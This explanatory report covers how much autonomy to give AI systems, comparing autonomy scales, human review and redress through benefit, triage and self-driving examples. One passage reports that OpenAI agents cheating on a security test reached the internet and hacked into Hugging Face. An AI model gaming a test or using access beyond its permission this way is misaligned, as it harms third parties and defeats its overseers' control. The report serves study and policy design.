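# How much autonomy to give an AI system, and how people harmed by it can obtain redress

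## What autonomy means and who answers for an AI system

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which its actions take effect without a person deciding on them, approving them or being able to stop them. Some systems only advise, some act once a person agrees, and some act alone, as a driverless taxi does when it brakes. Hospitals, banks and public agencies have to choose among these arrangements, and their choice affects who must explain a mistake, who must pay for it, and how the person harmed can obtain redress.

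An agency that pays a family benefit might use software to compare claims with other government records. The software flags one claimant as overpaid because the records suggest that she has moved abroad. The agency could have the software send her file to an official, who reads it and decides whether to stop the payment. It could have the software schedule the stop for Friday and notify an official, who can cancel it before then. Or it could let the software stop the payment itself overnight, so that the claimant finds out when the money does not arrive. These three arrangements use the same software and evidence, and differ only in how much autonomy the software has.

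### Capability and authority

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its capability, which people often confuse. Capability is how well the agent performs, and developers usually measure it with benchmark tests. They choose the agent's autonomy when they design it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined job. For example, an agency could let software that only compares two lists of names stop payments to thousands of families.

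Researchers often blur the distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how the field defines and tests agents, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a test is evidence of what an agent could do without supervision, but it doesn't show that people should leave the agent unsupervised.

Authority is what an organisation has permitted a system to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares it with the authority of an employee who could do a task alone but still has to ask for approval. In the paper's procedure, reviewers first rate the agent's capability, and the rating caps the authority it can receive. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the act is reversible and who would be accountable.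 If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level of authority. If it is too high even with a person in full control, the organisation should redesign the system before using it.

Rules about what an agent may do limit it only if something enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that this surprised the people who made them. An organisation that wants to know how autonomous its system is therefore has to look at what the system can do, as well as what the policy allows.

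Deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system also requires looking at the acts it can perform. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether anyone can undo an act depends on the act, not on who authorised it. A family that misses a month's rent because its benefit stopped is no better off if an official approved the stop. By the same reasoning, an agent that can read records but not change them may be fairly low-risk to run unsupervised.

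### Several legal problems under one word

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019) that lawyers have used "autonomy" for problems that have little in common. He separates them by looking at cars, weapons and official decisions. With driverless cars, the problem is managing risk. Most people would accept the cars if they caused fewer deaths than human drivers and the law settled who pays for the remaining deaths. With autonomous weapons, many people object on moral grounds to a machine choosing whom to kill, however accurate it is. When a public authority hands decisions to an algorithm, the problem is legitimacy, because citizens can expect the authority to follow a proper process as well as reach the right result.

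The benefit case raises the first and last of these concerns, risk and legitimacy, which need different answers. If the software makes fewer mistakes than officials do, that is a good reply to someone worried about risk, but it does not tell a claimant the reasons for the decision or whether the agency had the legal power to make it in this way. Chesterman's own example is the Australian "Robo-debt" programme of 2015, which calculated welfare debts by consistently applying an incomplete version of a complicated law. About one in five of the people who received debt notices should not have had them.

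Chesterman reserves the word "autonomous" for systems whose conclusions nobody can trace directly to a human author, which would normally exclude a rule-based program like that one. The distinction matters when someone has to explain a decision, since a programmer can read out a rule but may be unable to say why a trained model scored a claim as it did. The wider definition is more useful for redress, because a person whose payment has stopped needs it back whether the cause was a badly written rule or a neural network.

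On either definition, Chesterman sees nothing mysterious about machine autonomy. An autonomous system is usually one that takes decisions "without further input from a human", and the legal questions are whether, how and with what safeguards people should delegate those decisions. Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that the word itself can do harm. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers since Kant have used it for a rational being's capacity to live by its own moral principles, which is a ground for holding that being responsible. An organisation that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous" behaviour invokes some of the philosophers' meaning, which suggests that the system is responsible and draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it.

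### The parties

Disputes about AI systems often involve four parties. The developer builds the system or puts it on the market (European Union law calls this party the "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as the benefit agency. A supervising person, usually one of the deployer's staff, approves or monitors what the system does. The affected person is someone the system makes decisions about or who bears the consequences of its actions.

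Several companies often develop an AI system together. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system. One company supplies a general model, a contractor adapts it, a specialist firm prepares the medical data and another firm writes the surrounding software. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care but had little control over the design. The data firm may have strongly influenced the results but has no contact with patients.

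The people an AI system affects are often not its users. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman recounts that the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was off to avoid erratic driving, and the system could not alert the safety driver. The driver was probably watching a television show on her phone or another screen. Herzberg had no say in how Uber ran its test. An AI system's advice can also harm people who don't use it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Farrar describes, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. If an owner had followed that advice, workers who had never used the chatbot would have lost money.

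Definitions that measure autonomy by the user's involvement, such as Feng and colleagues', have two weaknesses. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so an agent could consult its "user" at every step without any person knowing what it was doing. Even a human user may be an official who loses nothing if a claimant's money stops.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the term "loop" to describe a person's role in supervising a system. With a human in the loop, a person approves or carries out each act before it takes effect. With a human on the loop (Chesterman writes "over"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the act takes effect without anyone reviewing it or being able to stop it. Among the agency's choices in the benefit case, the official who decides on the file is in the loop,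 the official who can cancel Friday's stop is on the loop, and the overnight cut leaves humans out of the loop.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses both a machine-learning model and human reviewers to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the model is trained on past fraud and gives each claim a risk score, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold.

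A human in the loop can still fail to catch errors on a large scale. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began a large programme of matching claimants against airline records held by the Home Office, to find people who had left the country. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and the letter asking for proof of residence went out only when the payment stopped. HMRC told the public spending watchdog that it had not used automated decision-making and that suspending a payment took a manual step by its staff, as the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records. HMRC later confirmed 59% of the claimants, about 14,000 people, as eligible. (The press summary, the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives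 a figure of over 8,000, which probably leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored automatically after checking employment records.)

The airline data had known faults. They recorded planned travel, including cancelled trips, and a Northern Ireland resident who flew out from there and came home through Ireland could appear to have emigrated. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs of a UK job before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full programme, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll search too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. A person still handled each suspension, but without the payroll evidence, which was the most likely to show that a match was wrong.

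For this reason lawyers and researchers distinguish a person's mere presence from meaningful human review, in which a trained person looks at the evidence and has the authority and information to change the outcome. The HMRC case also shows that the loop vocabulary covers the organisation's staff but leaves out the affected person. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it brought back the early payroll check and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. This gave claimants, who knew where they lived, a chance to stop the error.

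### Accountability, liability and redress

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court or a parliament. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Redress means putting a wrong right, by correction, apology, restoration or compensation.

Organisations that promise accountable AI may not be promising a remedy to people it harms. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that "accountability" in statements of AI principles often refers to impact assessments, audit or oversight, and that many sets of principles contain no provision for remedy. An agency could publish its audits and log every decision, yet still leave a family without money for months after wrongly stopping its payments. It could also provide redress by refunding every wrongly stopped payment within a day, but keep making such errors because it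 never found out why the software had flagged those people.

HMRC did better on accountability after the event than before it. It commissioned an internal audit, and its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, wrote to the Treasury Committee. The audit found that no senior person had been responsible for the whole programme. Staff at a working-level workshop in May 2025 had decided to drop the early payroll check without a formal risk assessment. The decision can therefore be traced to those staff, but they did not have the standing to accept that risk for thousands of families.

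HMRC apologised, restored payments with arrears and offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each on average. HMRC pointed to the low totals for complaints and compensation, which may mean that most people suffered little. But the totals would also be low if few claimants knew they could ask or had the energy to prove distress. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring a payment, so it is not known how long the typical family waited. HMRC paid the compensation under its own redress policy, so the payments did not settle whether the law required it to pay anything.

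Liability is hardest to establish where nobody was careless. An AI system has no legal personality, as the Law Commission explains, so a court can neither fine it nor order it to pay, and an injured person must sue a human being or an organisation instead. If everyone involved took reasonable care, negligence law may not require anyone to pay. Some writers call the moral version of this problem a responsibility gap. The Law Commission is cautious about the legal version, noting that gaps may never appear in many areas and that the law already leaves some harms people cause each other uncompensated.

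### What an agency gains and what becomes harder

The main argument for more autonomy is that it saves time and labour. The Law Commission observes that AI could process welfare applications faster and perhaps more cheaply, but that without oversight it could also deny claims unlawfully or accuse people of fraud they did not commit. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first stage of the Child Benefit programme, and a return over five years of about £14 for every £1 spent. Any agency would be reluctant to give up savings on that scale, and each extra check takes staff time. But while the savings went to the government, the burden of the missing check fell largely on eligible families, who had to prove where they lived, many of them probably by answering a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

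At HMRC, people made each suspension. When fewer people are involved, it is harder to find who decided. Zheng and colleagues observe that once staff no longer approve individual steps, failures come more often from the goals and limits someone set beforehand than from mistakes in carrying them out. The decision that harmed the claimant may then be a threshold that a manager chose a year earlier. Safin and Balta say the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker is growing longer and more opaque. Agents that delegate work lengthen it further. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, imagines one agent dividing a task among thousands of others, so that no human could easily reconstruct what happened.

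Medsker and Virmani would reply that people made all the choices that mattered, including the permissions and the decision to deploy. That is true, so nobody can use the excuse that the machine decided. But it helps a claimant less, because they have no record of those choices and may face half a dozen organisations that each made some of them. The practical answer is for the deployer to name, before the system starts, who answers for it and who will correct its mistakes. British law has required part of this for decades. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make many of the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided it is one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A claimant can therefore insist that some official is responsible for the computer, though the section does not specify what that official must do when the computer is wrong.

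## How to describe a system's autonomy

An agency that wants to limit what its software does on its own needs a description of the software that an auditor or a claimant's lawyer could check. Engineers have used numbered scales for this since the 1970s, but the scales measure different things, so the same level can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning a system that advises a person who asks it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant, at level 3.

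### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A computer of that period could handle short, predictable stretches of the work, such as unscrewing a nut once an operator had recorded the steps, but a person had to plan the job and deal with surprises. People now remember the report mainly for its ten-level scale of how an operator and a computer can divide a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restate it roughly as follows:

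1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
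9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

In the benefit example, software that flags a file for an official to decide is at about level 4. The stop that an official can cancel before Friday is at level 6, and the overnight stop is at level 7 or above. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the official learns afterwards. This affects redress because an official who never hears about a stopped payment cannot restore it unless the claimant complains.

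The ten levels describe a single decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They rate each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. Separate ratings are useful for a case like HMRC's Child Benefit programme. Staff suspended each payment by hand, so carrying out the decision would get a low rating. Acquiring and analysing information, where the errors began, would get much higher ratings.

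Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a design tool. A designer would first compare how different arrangements affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The researchers stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

### Road vehicles

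The familiar levels for self-driving cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 a feature such as adaptive cruise control helps with either speed or steering, and at Level 2 the car helps with both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on.

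Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in the conditions the system is designed for and in who takes over when it fails. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For example, a system's domain might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 work only within such a domain, whereas a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

A Level 3 system relies on a fallback-ready user. Connected Automated Driving's online glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) defines this as a qualified person who will respond when the system asks them to take over or when the car has an obvious fault. Levels 4 and 5 do not assume that such a person is available, so the system has to bring the car to a safe stop itself. Connected Automated Driving explains that driving and coping with a failure are separate abilities. A Level 3 car may drive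 itself well on a motorway but be unable to reach safety by itself when a sensor breaks.

Under SAE's J3016 standard, a level applies to the feature in use rather than the vehicle, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway. The level describes the role the designers intended a person to have, so a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver. An investigator can therefore use the level to work out who should have been watching the road, but needs other evidence to establish whether anyone was.

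The levels also leave out some of what a car does by itself. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment, so even a Level 0 car may brake without its driver's input. The standards bodies have marked the international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision, so the wording of the definitions may change.

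### Who turns an output into an action

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) to help policymakers compare very different systems. The framework includes four levels of "action autonomy", adapted from aviation. A system with no action autonomy cannot act on its output, which a person uses or ignores at will. A system with low autonomy acts if a person agrees (human in the loop), one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes (human on the loop), and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement (human out of the loop).

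This scale is quick to apply, but it does not measure how much an output influences the person who receives it. The OECD's experts rated a credit-scoring system as having low autonomy. They also recorded that applicants could not opt out and that the bank employees using the scores were amateurs. If those employees nearly always follow the score, the software in effect decides who gets a loan. An OECD presentation also gave the text generator GPT-3 a low rating, because a person has to do something with the text. Both ratings are correct under the definition, but neither shows how much harm a bad output could do.

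### The user's role

Feng and colleagues rate an AI agent's level of autonomy by the role its user plays. To show that developers can choose this level, they imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. The user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
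|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | The user plans the work and starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the tasks while the user does theirs | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time, and can see its progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
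| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The user approves or rejects such actions and can specify beforehand which ones need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, changing its approach when it meets an obstacle | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

A level 3 agent that is ready to write its report might ask the user what the report should contain. At level 4, the agent chooses a short document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The level 4 user has less to do but learns less about the choices the agent has made. Feng and colleagues warn that such users may start approving requests without thinking. They think level 5 may carry more risk than benefit in most cases, except possibly in sealed test environments or when the material is so complex that a person's intervention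 would make the result worse.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that can browse the web, write code and edit files still has low autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability holds less well at the middle levels, which require some skill from the agent. At level 3, the agent has to identify when its user can contribute something useful. At level 4, it has to recognise consequential actions that the user did not list, which they admit may be difficult. If an agent deletes a patient's record without recognising that this needs approval, its user was not in practice an approver, even if the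 developer intended them to be.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent does not exceed a particular level. The certifier would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

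Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing a database, the certificate could become invalid and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure for minor updates. This is sensible because a new tool can change what an agent can do without asking, but it would burden developers who update their agents every few weeks. Unlike the legal approval that driverless vehicles need, a certificate would be optional unless a legislature made it compulsory.

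The test that Feng and colleagues suggest is flawed because it partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. The certifier would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reached the pass mark, it would count as level 5. If not, a user would give it approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed, and the amount of help it needed would determine its level. An unreliable agent would fail the first round and so get a lower autonomy rating than a reliable one, even if both run unsupervised in practice. A certifier would therefore also need to check which controls the agent has when people use it. Inspecting the code would help, although Feng and colleagues regard that as only a preliminary check because it does not show how the agent and its user interact.

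### A hospital triage system on three scales

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software to decide the order in which doctors see patients. Each patient enters their symptoms at a kiosk, and a nurse attaches a monitor. The software uses the symptoms, the monitor's readings and the patient's medical record to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, then chooses an urgency category from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse has two minutes to change the category on a screen before the software moves the patient to the matching place in the queue. For a patient in category 1, the software also pages the resuscitation team immediately.

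| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four functions: acquiring information | Mostly automatic | The nurse attaches the monitor and the software collects everything else |
| Four functions: analysing information | Fully automatic | No person estimates the risk |
| Four functions: selecting a decision | Highly automatic | The software chooses the category, though the nurse can change it |
| Four functions: carrying out the decision | Automatic | The software changes the queue and sends the page |
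| Action autonomy | Medium for the queue, high for the page | The nurse can veto a category but cannot stop a page |
| User's role | No exact match; level 4 is probably nearest | The nurse can intervene, but the software does not ask for approval |

The two-minute veto fits the OECD's medium level exactly, but Feng and colleagues have no level for a system that acts unless someone objects. The nurse can overwrite the software's choice, as a collaborator could, but if she spends those two minutes with another patient, she has no more influence than an observer. It is also unclear who the user is, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That could be the patient at the kiosk, who has no log to read and no off-switch.

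The OECD rating depends on what the assessor counts as the action. The software has medium action autonomy if the action is changing the queue, but none if it is treating the patient, because a doctor does that. An assessor could defend the second rating with the same reasoning that gave the credit-scoring system a low one. But if the software puts a patient who is having a heart attack in category 4, hours may pass before any doctor has a chance to notice.

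The hospital might respond by requiring the nurse to confirm every category. The OECD rating for the queue would fall from medium to low, and the nurse would become an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. On the four-function scale, the ratings for acquiring and analysing information would not change. If the screen showed only the category, the nurse would still have little basis for disagreeing with it. Of the three scales, only the four-function one would show this problem.

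### Objections to levels

As the triage example shows, a single number can hide differences between the parts of a task. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, tries to capture more of these differences. Its five levels for AI agents reflect how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and whether it can reach the open internet. But an assessor still has to combine these factors into one level, and an agent with a narrow job and full web access could fit two. Interface acknowledges that nobody has a settled way to measure the levels.

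A single number can work well for describing autonomy when everyone is describing the same task. J3016 covers driving and little else, so "Level 3" gives a lawyer or an insurer useful information about who should take over. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 as evidence that levels can support regulation. The framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. A single number is a reasonable way to decide which systems to examine first, if the examination then looks at each function.

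Readers also tend to treat levels as stages of progress. Morris and colleagues encourage this by suggesting that AI systems will reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities grow. Car makers have an incentive to suggest that they have nearly reached the next level, and some people have used labels such as "Level 2-Plus". The chair of the J3016 committee rejected these labels in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying, "There are no in-betweens!" A car either needs a driver or does not. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of his levels more seriously than expected.

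A higher level on these scales is not necessarily better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers had proposed intermediate levels partly to keep operators involved, so that they would understand what was happening when they had to step in. Feng and colleagues also deny that a more autonomous agent is simply a better one. Still, numbering the levels from 1 to 5 suggests progress. An organisation can reduce this problem by writing "the nurse approves each category" instead of "level 4".

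A third difficulty is that an agent's autonomy can change from one action to the next. The triage software gives the nurse time to veto a queue position but not a page, so one rating for the whole system would be wrong about one of them. SAE avoids this by rating the feature in use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may carry it out. Its scale runs from A0, where the agent may only observe, to A4, where it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents, which the older scales do not cover. Rating every action of an agent with dozens of tools would take a long time, but an organisation could group the harmless actions and rate the rest individually.

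Assessors may also disagree about the rating. In June 2021 the OECD asked people to classify seven systems and received 151 complete responses. The question about autonomy had three possible answers, and on average only 56% of respondents chose the same one. The 28 people who rated AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, mostly agreed, but the 26 who rated the credit-scoring system did not, perhaps because they made different assumptions about how closely a bank follows the score. In another OECD test, however, most participants rated action autonomy correctly for all but two of the systems. The OECD concluded that assessors need to know the specific application and context, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from vague descriptions of the systems and not from the scale.

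Finally, the models may not predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher that models based on human information processing may not describe behaviour in complex workplaces. This is a good reason not to treat a level as evidence that supervision works. An organisation has to test that separately. The levels can still be useful for recording who is supposed to do what.

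### A template

A description in plain words avoids most of these problems. It should state the function, the conditions in which the system may perform it, who can stop it, how quickly they have to act, and who takes over if it fails. An organisation should complete one for each action that could seriously harm someone. For the triage system, the entries might be:

| | Moving a patient in the queue | Paging the resuscitation team |
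|---|---|---|
| Function | The software chooses an urgency category and reorders the queue | The software calls the team to any patient in category 1 |
| Conditions | Adults who can use the kiosk, with a working monitor and an available medical record | The same |
| Who can stop it | The triage nurse | Nobody can stop the page; the nurse can send the team away |
| How fast | Within two minutes, before the queue changes; the nurse can still move the patient later | Only after the page has gone out |
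| Who takes over | The triage nurse sorts patients by hand | The triage nurse calls the team by telephone |

The hospital should check the "how fast" entry by watching the department at work. A two-minute veto window offers little protection if the nurse is usually away from the screen for five minutes.

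## How to choose the level of autonomy

The hospital's template records that a nurse has two minutes to change a patient's place in the queue, but the hospital still has to decide whether the software should move patients at all. To do that, it has to compare the harm from the software's mistakes with the cost of having someone check its work, and estimate how many mistakes the checker would find. The choice depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it would affect, how much time there is to intervene, how visible the errors are, and how accurate the software is compared with the people it would replace.

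### The six factors

The severity of a possible mistake matters most when it is very low or very high. Staff can put up with software that shelves a library's new books in the wrong order, but a patient may die if triage software puts a heart attack in category 4. In between, an organisation should consider the people a mistake would hurt most as well as the average case, since a stopped benefit payment can inconvenience one family and cause another to miss a month's rent. Feng and colleagues think their lowest level of autonomy, with the user as operator, suits high-stakes tasks that need expertise.

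Reversibility determines how much of the harm from an error lasts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, ranks it as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". An agency that stops a payment by mistake can pay the arrears later, but if the family has already been evicted, the money does not give them their home back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends that an agent get a person's confirmation before it sends an email, deletes a file or buys something.

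A program that misapplies a rule also affects every claimant the rule covers until somebody corrects it, not just the claimants one official handles. Suppose that software wrongly stops 50 families' payments each day, and that complaints take ten days to reach someone who can change the program. By then 500 families will have lost money. A daily limit on how many payments the software can stop would reduce that number even if the software became no more accurate.

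The time available may rule out some levels of autonomy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time before an act must happen with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time is too short for a person to approve each act, the organisation must either let the system act without approval or leave the task to people. Emergency braking is a good candidate for autonomy because a driver cannot approve it in the last second before a crash. Expecting a person to take over at short notice is risky, and Chesterman reports that by 2019 several car makers planned to skip Level 3 for this reason. Benefit agencies have more freedom because they usually set their own deadlines. HMRC, for example, gave claimants time to respond by waiting a month before suspending payments.

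Some errors are much harder to detect than others. A lender learns that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a claimant who would notice a missing payment may overlook a benefit that the software failed to offer. When errors are hard to detect, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, so the organisation needs an independent check, such as having staff decide a random sample of cases again from the beginning.

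The last factor is how accurate the software is compared, on the same cases, with the staff who would otherwise do the work. The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that machine learning will often make fewer errors overall than people where there is plenty of past data to predict from. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgement, which had a far lower success rate. But software that makes fewer mistakes overall than staff might still wrongly refuse more people, or make most of its mistakes about one ethnic group.

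*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a seventh consideration, whether an opponent can influence the system's inputs. A fraudster who learns which details trigger a flag can avoid them, so an accuracy figure based on last year's claims may be too high.

### Choosing for each type of action

Under these factors, different actions by the same system can need different levels of autonomy. Software at a benefit agency might flag a claim, ask the claimant for documents, suspend a payment and restore it. If it wrongly restores a payment, the agency loses some money that it may recover, but a wrongful suspension may leave a family unable to pay its rent. The agency could therefore let the software restore payments by itself but require an official to approve each suspension. HMRC did something similar when it restored some Child Benefit payments automatically. If the agency set a single level for the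 whole system, either families would wait for an official to approve each restoration, or the software would suspend payments without approval.

Setting levels by action also saves the reviewers' attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common method in which the designer rates each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. The software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This is meant to prevent "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "approve" without reading them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that reviews get worse when requests are frequent or rushed. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore review the few that could do serious harm less carefully.

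The method depends on putting actions in the right categories. If the categories are too broad, they block safe actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to maintain a very long list. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. Reading a medical record and sending an email may each be safe, but an agent that does both can leak the record. The organisation therefore needs rules for sequences of actions as well.

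### When a reviewer is worth adding

For actions in the middle category, a short calculation shows whether a human reviewer would do more good than harm. It needs five quantities:

- p, the share of decisions the software gets wrong
- c, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches
- H, the harm from one wrong decision, in money
- k, the cost of reviewing one decision
- w, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides

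If the software acts alone, the expected harm per decision is p × H. A reviewer leaves some errors in place, which costs p × (1 − c) × H, and spoils some correct decisions, which costs (1 − p) × w × H. The review itself costs k. Review is cheaper than letting the software act alone when

p × c × H > k + (1 − p) × w × H.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm the reviewer causes.

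Suppose that an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which the software gets 2% wrong. Each error costs €5,000, each review costs €15 and the reviewer wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct decisions. The result depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

| | Software alone | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors that remain | 200 | 80 | 160 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 0 | 49 | 49 |
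| Harm from wrong decisions | €1,000,000 | €645,000 | €1,045,000 |
| Cost of review | €0 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Total | €1,000,000 | €795,000 | €1,195,000 |

A reviewer must catch 39.5% of errors for the review to break even. One who catches only 20% corrects 40 errors and introduces 49, so the agency pays €150,000 and ends up with nine more wrong decisions than it would have without review. With these figures, a reviewer who catches less than 24.5% makes the results worse even if the review is free. The agency therefore has to test its reviewers to measure their catch rate.

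More accurate software makes a reviewer harder to justify. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, the reviewer must catch 79.5% of errors to break even. Below about 0.8%, even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than they saved. Reducing wrongful overrides can help more than catching more errors. At the original 2% error rate, reducing the rate of wrongful overrides, w, from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the break-even catch rate to about 20%.

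The formula assumes that a wrongful override does as much harm as a software error, which is often untrue. If an official's only power is to cancel a suspension, a wrongful override lets someone keep a payment they should have lost. If that costs €500 instead of €5,000, the break-even catch rate is about 17%. Reviewing only decisions that go against the claimant is therefore often more cost-effective than reviewing all of them.

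The agency could also review only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software can identify 2,000 doubtful decisions that contain 150 of the 200 errors. Reviewing only those brings the total cost to about €626,000 with the better reviewer and €926,000 with the worse one, so either reviewer is now worth having. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, in which the agent asks for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved the result. But software can assign high confidence to a wrong decision. When airline records showed a cancelled trip as a departure, a program relying on them would have had no particular basis for flagging the match as doubtful.

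*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models agents whose unreviewed errors lead to further errors. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action, k again the cost of a review, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread. The total cost is lowest when the share of actions left unreviewed is (k − h) ÷ (2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, h is a third of k, and the best policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If h is greater than k, the best policy is to review everything. But the model assumes that review is perfect. In the agency's case, h is €100 and k is €15, so the best policy under the model would be to review every decision, which would cost an extra €195,000 with the worse reviewer.

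### What the calculation leaves out

If a claimant has a legal right to a hearing, to reasons or to a human decision, the agency cannot refuse it, even if providing it would cost more than it saves.

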